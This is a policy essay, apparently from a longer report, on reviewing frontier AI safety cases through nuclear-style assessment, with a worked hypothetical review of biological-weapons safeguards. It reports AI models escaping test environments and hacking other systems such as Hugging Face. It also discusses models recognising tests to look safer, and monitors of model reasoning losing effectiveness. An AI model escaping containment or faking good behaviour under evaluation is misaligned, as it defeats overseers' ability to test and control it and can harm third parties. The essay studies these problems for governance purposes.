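A safety case usually ends with an unqualified statement, such as "this model does not pose an unacceptable risk", which doesn't show how confident its authors are. In a 2025 paper, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied the Assurance 2.0 method to the cyber argument. They found it difficult to give meaningful probabilities for the individual claims, but trying to do so led them to look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a claim might be false. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first.

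A list of defeaters is probably more useful to a decision-maker than one overall percentage, because a board can't tell from "We are 90% confident" what to do next. If one of the defeaters is "the model may have recognised that this was a test", the board can ask for another experiment.

Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, considered the reverse problem of using AI inside nuclear plants. They concluded that it would be hard to provide the certainty the nuclear industry expects with traditional safety cases. OpenAI has acknowledged a similar difficulty with its own models.

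### Can authors judge their own work?

The most serious criticism of safety cases, which predates frontier AI, is that people who set out to show that something is safe tend to find evidence that it is. *The Nimrod Review*, written by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, explained how the safety case for Nimrod aircraft missed the hazard that destroyed one of them. The people responsible for the case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting a known fact. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified".

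The project even had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ. According to Haddon-Cave, QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generalized the argument in 2011 in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. She attributed the problem to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust evidence that supports what one already believes. An author who tries to be objective can still overlook a danger, and a reviewer may not notice what a persuasive document leaves out. She proposed that engineers try to show that a system is *unsafe*.

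If an AI model fails to break into a test network during an evaluation, its developers may conclude that it lacks the ability. If it succeeds, they may suspect that the solution was in its training data and discard the result. Either conclusion may be correct, but a team that wants to release the model will probably examine the success much more closely than the failure.

#### Replies to the criticism

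Haddon-Cave wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases", whose authors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues proposed using both. Outside experts would write a risk case against the model, the developer would answer it, and a regulator would decide after hearing both sides. They wanted experts to put at least as much effort into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggested that regulators help pay for the risk case.

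Feakins and colleagues pointed out that Britain's Ministry of Defence had considered risk cases and rejected them. They preferred to build the search for hazards into the safety case from the start, with a log that records each hazard and what the developer did about it. This can work if the people keeping the log want to find problems. But the Nimrod had a hazard list too, and most of its entries were still open or unclassified.

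Some researchers doubt that safety cases are worth writing. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the format harms developers' thinking and that they should put their effort into gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues replied that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence about risk throughout development. The disagreement is partly about the name, since both sides oppose writing a persuasive document after the decision has been made. However, Greenblatt is right that polishing an argument takes staff time that could be used to test the model.

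A well-funded opponent looks like the strongest of the available remedies, because it does not depend on the author's ability to doubt its own work. But the opponent must have access to the evidence, and someone must be obliged to answer its objections. Both conditions are hard to guarantee when the opponent relies on the company's goodwill.

### Who reviews frontier AI in late 2026

By December 2026 several organisations were reviewing frontier models, but few had both detailed access and the power to stop one.

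| Reviewer | Access | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's senior staff | The full safety case and a colleague's criticism of it | Each reviewer can stop a training run |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to share | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the company agrees to share | None |
| US government | Some models, up to 30 days before release | None under its voluntary framework, though it has used export controls |
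| European Commission | Can carry out its own evaluations | Can restrict a model's access to the EU market |

#### Review inside OpenAI

OpenAI already had a procedure for deciding on releases. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders' decisions.

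Two developments in the summer of 2026 led OpenAI to go further, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One was early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. The other was an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped the controls on a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. The damage occurred before any release, so a safety case that covered only public use would not have helped.

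In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before the company continued any frontier training run that used reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that matching the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

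The Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) described the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The case has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, contains it and monitors it. Another member of the team then looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk in a "dissent report", to which the training team has to respond. Senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it announced them.

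Other parts of the procedure apply after training has begun. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run stops automatically. OpenAI must also be ready to pause all affected runs if someone discovers a problem that undermines the safety case, such as a new security flaw. Auditors must have enough access to check what the case contains.

The dissent report directly addresses Leveson's criticism, and the single veto is an unusually strong safeguard for a company to impose on itself. But the dissenter, the training team and the people with vetoes all work for OpenAI, which wants to train the model. Although a colleague can find a technical mistake as well as an outsider can, it is harder for a colleague to tell the chief scientist that the company should lose three months to its competitors.

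On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the system to a model's whole life, from research to staff use to public release, with a review before the model moves to each new stage. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reported that OpenAI now trains its models without an internet connection and can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The stopping time is a useful claim for a safety case because an auditor can test it by giving the order and timing the response.

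#### The dispute over the dismissed researchers

Shortly after announcing its guidelines, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led the safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information.

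Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. But internal challenge works only if employees know what they may say and to whom, and part of the researchers' complaint was that they no longer knew this.

That autumn David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, also left. He argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

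#### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that the danger from its models is low. They are not formally safety cases, but they serve much the same purpose. In August 2026, Anthropic used its latest report, which runs to 186 pages, to explain why it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

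METR has reviewed several of these reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it received redacted and unredacted drafts. For a review published in March 2026, it also read an unredacted version of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. Anthropic revised that report during the review, so the review had at least some effect on the argument.

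METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 report on whether Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research and so contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse and the answers were weak evidence about the overall risk. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no", and criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

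METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model. Like the early safety reports for the AP1000, Anthropic's document failed to support a claim that may well have been true. The review came too late to affect the release, and the reviewers could reach a conclusion partly because the model had by then been on the market for some time without any public sign that it was automating a whole field of research.

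The August report covered February to July 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers, automated filters that help prevent dangerous uses. Any safety argument that relied on those filters during that time would have rested on a false premise. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, though Zvi Mowshowitz added in *Anthropic Risk Report* that his favourable view assumed the company was not leaving out the worst of what it knew.

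According to ai.rud.is, the same report rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence than before, because models were scoring near the maximum on Anthropic's best tests of this ability. With scores that high, the tests could no longer show that a model fell short of a dangerous level.

METR's reviews have found real errors, and METR has much better access than the public. The weakness of these reviews is that the company decides when they happen, what METR may see and what it may publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. It states that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. This helps readers judge a redacted report, as long as they trust METR.

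#### Government review

The UK AI Security Institute can test models and advise their developers but has no power to forbid a release. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out any licensing requirement.

In practice, the US government has intervened more forcefully. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release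 information about the framework. Developers therefore cannot know what evidence would satisfy the government, and outsiders cannot judge whether its questions are sensible.

The European Union has clearer powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Providers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems.

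These cases may test how much of a developer's research the law covers. Some lawyers argue that it exempts testing before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company intends to comply with European and Californian law, applies to models it has released and only sometimes to those it uses internally. If those lawyers are right, the Commission would have little power over the stage at which the Hugging Face incident happened.

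In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to strengthen public bodies so that they could evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. The company later proposed requiring all leading developers to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. But it left open where the first threshold should be and how a company would pass the check, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

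### The American bills

Members of the US Congress had made three major proposals for regulating frontier AI by 4 December 2026, and none is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

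They differ in when the government would become involved:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but would not set binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to the proposal in *Certified Safe*.
- The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm to third parties from their models' unintended actions, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

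Evaluators placed inside companies would avoid the main weakness of METR's position, because they would not need an invitation and could see a model before its developer had finished it. But after months in a company's offices, they might come to share its outlook. Most of the draft's measures would not begin until 18 months after it became law.

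## Putting a frontier AI safety case through the same steps

No regulator has yet put a frontier AI model through a process like GDA, but many researchers expect nuclear regulation to offer useful lessons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a survey of that work, describes researchers who study domestic safety rules as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks.

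A hypothetical example helps show which parts of GDA would carry over. Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to sell access to it. In tests without safeguards, the model could give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer submits a safety case claiming that its safeguards prevent the model from giving this help, since it cannot argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. A team of government reviewers then assesses the case by following the Office for Nuclear Regulation's (ONR's) steps.

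The example uses the structure of *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which presents an argument of this kind for an imaginary developer. The reviewers, their questions and the figures are hypothetical unless a source is named.

### Agreeing the scope

The reviewers first have to decide whether it makes sense to review the risk of biological weapons separately. According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case covering every risk throughout a model's life did not seem feasible at the time. A narrower case is more practical but can leave out too much. ONR refuses to assess a safety system without the plant around it, and the reviewers should refuse to assess the developer's filter alone for the same reason. They also need to examine anything that could make the filter irrelevant, such as theft of the model's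 weights.

ONR does not issue a Design Acceptance Confirmation (DAC) for part of a plant. By that standard, the developer could get a favourable statement about its model's biological weapons risk, but not a general verdict that the model is safe.

The developer and the reviewers then settle what is under review. In the table, the first three rows correspond to a reactor's design reference and the last three to its generic site envelope.

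| | What the developer fixes | A change that would need new review |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One saved version of the weights | Further training |
| Tools | Web search and a program for running code | Control of laboratory equipment |
| Safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests, a filter on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans | A less sensitive filter |
| Users | People who have proved their identity | Anonymous users |
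| Access | The developer's servers, through its website or a customer's software | Weights that customers can download |
| Permitted uses | Office work, programming, teaching and ordinary biology | Research on dangerous diseases |

Freezing the safeguards creates a problem that reactor vendors do not have. People keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of wording a request that get past the safeguards. In Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues' example, the developer updates its model and filters every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks. Having to wait for permission would make the developer less safe, because known jailbreaks would keep working in the meantime.

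GDA offers a partial solution by letting a vendor that has not yet chosen a pump specify how well the pump must perform. The AI developer could likewise fix the filter's minimum performance and the tests that every update must pass. It could then update the filter daily without asking permission, as long as each version passed.

### The fundamental review

At this stage, the reviewers ask whether the argument would support the claim if all the evidence turned out as the developer expects. The developer makes four narrower claims:

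- The model could add to the danger only by helping people with little relevant training.
- Getting past the safeguards would take these people so long that the model would be of little use to them.
- If someone finds a quicker way past the safeguards, the developer will correct the problem or restrict access within a month.
- The developer will keep the safeguards in place for as long as it offers the model.

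The first claim is the most doubtful. The developer says its model will not give serious help to *anyone*, but the rest of its argument covers only novices, whom Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A trained biologist would need different help and might find it easier to disguise a harmful request as ordinary research. The developer must either narrow its main claim or add an argument about experts. The reviewers can find this gap by reading the safety case, before anyone tests the model.

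They also need to know whether a month is fast enough. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues simulated a jailbreak that suddenly defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because each person trying to cause harm would still need a long time to succeed. A developer that responded within a month would therefore be in time. But a promise to respond within a month would be nearly worthless if someone could cause the harm within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open question, which could be a showstopper for the reviewers.

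### The detailed review

The reviewers now examine the evidence, starting with how much the safeguards slow people down. In the method that Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues propose, experts write harmful requests that represent what a real attacker would ask. A red team then tries to get useful answers with the safeguards switched on, and the developer records how long this takes.

Suppose a novice using the unprotected model would need 100 hours to reach a certain chance of success, and getting past the safeguards takes another 200. With the safeguards, reaching the same chance takes 300 hours, so a novice who would give up after 250 never reaches it.

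The developer can turn these times into an estimate of risk:

added risk = *a* × *D* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

Here *a* is the number of serious attempts each year and *D* is the expected damage from a successful one. The average chance of success is *p*₁ with the protected model and *p*₀ without any model. Both averages account for how long different people are willing to keep trying.

Suppose there are ten attempts a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The unprotected model raises this chance to 1 in 1,000, and the protected model raises it to 1 in 50,000. If we leave out *D*, the unprotected model would add about one success per 100 years, and the protected model about one per 10,000 years.

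If the limit is one added success per 5,000 years, the developer passes. But if there are really 30 attempts a year, the protected model adds one success per 3,300 years and the developer fails, even though the model is the same. Nobody knows the true number of attempts. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, though they think it is generally better than having no model.

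The reviewers can check the developer's tests by reading a sample of the red team's conversations and asking a second team to repeat part of the work. The second team should write its own harmful requests, because a gap in the developer's list would otherwise affect both sets of results.

#### A Query

> The safety case states that the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. Who wrote the requests, how did testers score partly helpful answers, and did they try again after a refusal?

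Real developers publish figures like this. Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on biological weapons for its Muse Spark model, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026). The number is hard to interpret without the answers to the Query. If each new wording of a request has an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tries 50 wordings has about a 64% chance of getting an answer. If the model nearly always refuses a dangerous request however it is worded, trying more wordings helps much less.

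#### An Observation

> The red team used only the developer's website. The agreed scope also includes access through customers' software, which can send thousands of requests automatically. The required action is to repeat the tests through every permitted form of access.

This is an Observation because the developer has to do new work. The safeguards may work equally well when the model is used through customers' software. If so, only the safety case will change.

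#### An Issue

> The safety case treats the model's refusals and the separate filter as independent, but the developer trained both on the same examples. The developer should measure how often both fail on the same request and consider adding a different kind of safeguard.

In the AI example, the model fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests, and the filter misses 1% of all harmful requests. The developer multiplies these figures and claims that only 1 in 5,000 harmful requests gets past both, which assumes that the two fail independently. But when the reviewers look only at requests that the model failed to refuse, they find that the filter misses 30% of them. The true figure is therefore 0.6%, or about 1 in 170, which is 30 times worse than the developer claimed. The Health and Safety Executive made the same objection to the EPR's two computer systems.

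Retraining the filter on different examples might help. The developer could also give detailed answers about advanced biology only to people at institutions it has checked. That safeguard would have its own weaknesses, such as dishonest employees, but a prompt cleverly worded to get past the model would not defeat it.

### Acceptance, with one matter left over

Suppose the developer narrows its main claim to cover only novices, repeats the tests and adds the institutional checks. The reviewers are satisfied and issue a statement that names the model version, the safeguards and the permitted users and uses.

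ONR also expects a reactor vendor to record every assumption and commitment in its safety case that the future operator must put into practice. The AI developer's record would include the one-month deadline and the filter's minimum performance. *Certified Safe* similarly proposes that a regulator issue instructions for keeping each approved model safe.

One matter depends on a company that has not yet become a customer. It plans to build the model into software for university laboratories. The developer will see only the company's account, so it cannot ban an individual scientist. The reviewers leave the company the equivalent of an Assessment Finding:

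> Before any laboratory gets access, show that you can trace a suspicious request to one person and block that person.

ONR can enforce an Assessment Finding because the operator needs its permission to continue building. A popular model may have thousands of business customers, and no regulator has similar power over them. The developer would probably have to enforce the finding itself by denying access to customers that did not comply.

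The reviewers would also need to set a much shorter expiry date than the ten years ONR allows, because a new jailbreak could undermine the acceptance in its first week. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification, because attackers' methods and models' abilities keep changing.

### How well the comparison holds

In the example, GDA's steps help the reviewers find real weaknesses. But the developer is patient and cooperative, and the reviewers have all the time and authority they need. Reactors and AI models also differ in ways that could make the process fail.

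#### Four years is too long

OpenAI published its assessment of Astra on 1 September 2026. Its *Safety* news page lists a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November. If OpenAI kept releasing a major new version every 11 weeks, it would release about 19 more during a four-year review, and few people would still be using the reviewed model by the time the reviewers accepted it.

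Much of the time in GDA goes on work that AI reviewers might avoid or do earlier. Reactor vendors have spent years rewriting documents that lacked the information British regulators asked for. AI reviewers could start reviewing the safeguards while the developer was still training the model, just as nuclear regulators start with an incomplete design. If the developer used the same identity check for its next model, the reviewers would not need to assess it again.

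Even so, a serious review might take several months, and somebody would have to make the developer wait. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes a former safety lead who wants releases to involve "careful, time-consuming planning". But the pressure is to release quickly. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees warned executives about weak security months before the company's models escaped from a test. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

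#### There are few agreed standards

Feakins and colleagues date the first formal safety cases in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965, so ONR's inspectors can draw on six decades of practice, while AI reviewers have very little. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, notes that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories with specified safeguards, whereas AI has no comparable scale. It recommends that government agencies publish one within six months.

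Frontier AI developers already share some practices. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three early frameworks all included tests during training, before release and afterwards, and conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A reviewer can learn from these documents when a developer should test its filter, but not how good the filter has to be.

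Reviewers could develop more specific standards by comparing developers. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes xAI's commitment to restrict detailed help at five critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, which xAI identified with outside specialists. Reviewers could then ask a developer that protected only three of these steps about the other two. Nuclear regulators use relevant good practice in much the same way. However, comparing developers would not reveal a weakness that they all shared.

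#### Nobody can calculate what a model will do

Engineers can use physics to predict how hot a reactor's fuel will become after a pipe breaks, then check the prediction with an experiment, but nobody can calculate from a model's weights whether it will answer a given request. OpenAI at first thought that Astra might reach the company's critical level for cybersecurity, and needed more tests to conclude that it had.

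AI reviewers could ask for evidence of careful development as well as independent tests, as ONR did for the EPR's protection software. They could also give more weight to safeguards that engineers design in the ordinary way, such as identity checks or limits on how many requests an account can send.

Random tests like those planned for the EPR's software are less informative here, however, because attackers do not choose requests at random. An attacker who finds one wording that works can use it every time, so the average failure rate may be a poor measure of the danger.

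#### A model may notice that it is being tested

Steel behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may recognise a test and give safer answers than it would give a customer. Bu (卜) reports that OpenAI's guidelines for training require staff to track this behaviour.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues gave two reasons for thinking it would not undermine a case about biological weapons. They thought a model was unlikely to have goals of its own that involved helping novices cause this kind of harm, and that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The second reason dates from 2025, and more capable models have made it less convincing. The first still supports the biological weapons case fairly well, but it would not support a claim that a model will stay inside its test environment, because a model might have many reasons to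 leave.

Staff can sometimes detect the problem by reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but this method may be getting less effective. Korbak and colleagues mention in their open letter that one of them investigated a drop in how well staff could monitor this reasoning in Astra-class models.

When steelmakers falsified their records, ONR could use independent tests. Independent tests of an AI model would be less conclusive, because the model might also recognise these as tests and behave differently. Reviewers would also need to compare its behaviour in tests with records of its ordinary use, which don't exist until people start using it.

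#### The danger starts before release

The hypothetical AI model already exists when its developer submits the safety case, whereas a reactor that exists only on paper cannot release radiation. The developer has also run the model without safeguards to find out what it can do. A thief who copied the model at that stage could remove or ignore every safeguard the case describes.

The Hugging Face incident happened during this kind of testing. OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards so it could measure their full hacking ability.

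The best response is to borrow from both GDA and the licensing that follows it. ONR can stop work at hold points during construction, and an AI regulator could similarly require developers to get permission before training a model, letting staff use it or selling it. OpenAI already holds its own reviews between similar stages.

The first decision would rest on the weakest evidence because the model would not exist yet and could not be tested. Reviewers could still check things that do not depend on the model's exact abilities, such as the security of the computers and the procedure for stopping a training run. They would need to review the case again during training if the model became more capable than the developer had predicted.

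#### Some users are trying to cause harm

Most accidents in a reactor's safety case begin with a broken part, a mistake or bad weather. The AI developer has to protect against people who look for weak points and change their methods when an attempt fails. A nuclear regulator would treat that as a security question.

ONR assesses safety and security together in GDA but judges them differently. The British government decides what threat a plant must withstand. According to ONR's guidance, the planned actions of an "intelligent adversary" are less suited to numerical estimates of risk than many safety problems are. ONR therefore does not apply the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test to security decisions.

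That practice casts doubt on the calculation in the hypothetical safety case, whose answer depended on whether there were 10 or 30 attempts a year. Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for frontier AI, but the practice also counts against applying it to this claim. The government could instead define an attacker, for example a person with $30,000, six months to spend and no biological training. The developer would have to show that its safeguards would stop that person. Reviewers could test this by hiring people who fit the description, without guessing how many real attackers there are.

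One weakness of this method is that safeguards that defeat the attacker the government specifies may fail against a better one, so the government has to choose well and update its choice. Someone also has to decide when protection becomes too expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%. A regulator that did not use ALARP would need another way to decide whether to ask for more protection.

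Safety and security can also conflict, as Verma and Williams point out about nuclear plants. If the reviewers publish their Observation about customers' software, outside experts can help improve the hypothetical developer's safeguards. But attackers would also learn where nobody had tested the safeguards. The reviewers should probably wait until the developer has fixed any weakness, then publish the Observation with the sensitive details removed.

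#### There is no licence behind the review

GDA is voluntary, but a plant's operator must have a nuclear site licence. A vendor that leaves a GDA Issue unresolved may be unable to sell its reactor, because the buyer will face similar questions from ONR before construction. In most countries, an AI developer can release a model without answering its reviewers' questions.

Customers and insurers could supply some of the missing pressure. Government departments, hospitals and banks could refuse to buy a model without a favourable review, and insurers could charge more to cover it. This would give reviewers some influence over a company that depends on such customers, but much less over one that mainly sells to the public or gives its weights away. It would not address the risks of a model that the developer keeps for its own use.

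A voluntary review would still produce better evidence than no review, and a government that later gained the power to block models could use that evidence. But GDA's record does not show that voluntary review works by itself, because every vendor in the completed assessments knew that ONR would eventually decide whether anyone could build its reactor.

### Three ways to adapt the process

A regulator could shorten GDA for AI in at least three ways. Nobody has tried any of them on a frontier model in this form, so the comparison relies on experience with reactors and on the hypothetical case.

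#### Review the framework once and each model briefly

The reviewers could spend a year or more on the developer's safety framework. They would examine how the developer chooses danger thresholds, recruits red teams and decides whether two safeguards are independent. For each new model, they would mainly check that the developer had followed the framework, which might take a few weeks.

This would concentrate the slowest work on questions that come up every time. It would also test the justification for the framework itself, which Buhl and colleagues think a safety case must include.

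However, the framework may not last. OpenAI was rewriting its framework by August 2026, 16 months after the previous version, because Astra was close to a critical threshold. A developer is most likely to change its rules when a model surprises it, which is also when an old review of those rules is least useful. The brief check could also miss problems in how the developer applied the framework. In the example, the framework might correctly require independent safeguards, but someone would still have to discover that the developer had trained both safeguards on the same examples.

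#### Review a family of models within stated limits

The reviewers could instead do one detailed review that also covered later models, provided those models stayed within certain limits, similar to the generic site envelope. The developer might have to keep the same safeguards, add no new tools and show that each new model scored below a set level on tests of biological knowledge.

Suppose that a detailed review takes six months and a check against the limits takes three weeks. Reviewing five models separately would take 30 months of work, while reviewing the first in detail and checking the other four would take about nine. The family approach also gives the developer a reason to keep safeguards that work, since replacing them would mean another detailed review.

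Choosing limits that correspond to the danger is difficult. An engineer can measure the air temperature at a new site and compare it with the temperature in the safety case. A test score measures what a model can do for an attacker much less directly, and a small amount of extra training could make a model more helpful with dangerous biology without changing its general scores much. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning from aviation, because the Federal Aviation Administration approved it, with its new flight-control software, as a version of an older aircraft.

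This adaptation keeps more of what made GDA useful than the other two, because reviewers examine at least one real model in depth. It would suit a series of small updates better than major changes, so a model with a new training method or a large jump in ability should start a new family.

#### Stop after the fundamental review

The reviewers could also stop at the point where ONR issues a Step 2 statement. They would read the main claims, look for flaws serious enough to block approval, and publish a list of unresolved questions. This might take weeks for an AI model, so they could do it for every major release, and they would need fewer specialists than for a full assessment.

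In the example, the reviewers would find that the developer's argument left out trained biologists. They would also ask whether the one-month deadline was short enough and might suspect that the two safeguards shared a weakness. But they would not have the test result showing that the filter missed 30% of the requests that got past the model. If the developer replied that its safeguards were independent, the reviewers would have little evidence to dispute this.

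A reactor vendor can safely stop after Step 2 because ONR will still carry out a detailed assessment before anyone builds the plant. If an AI developer could release its model after the fundamental review, the detailed assessment might never happen. A short review would therefore be most useful for deciding which models need a longer one, and the regulator would need the power to delay their release until the longer review was finished.
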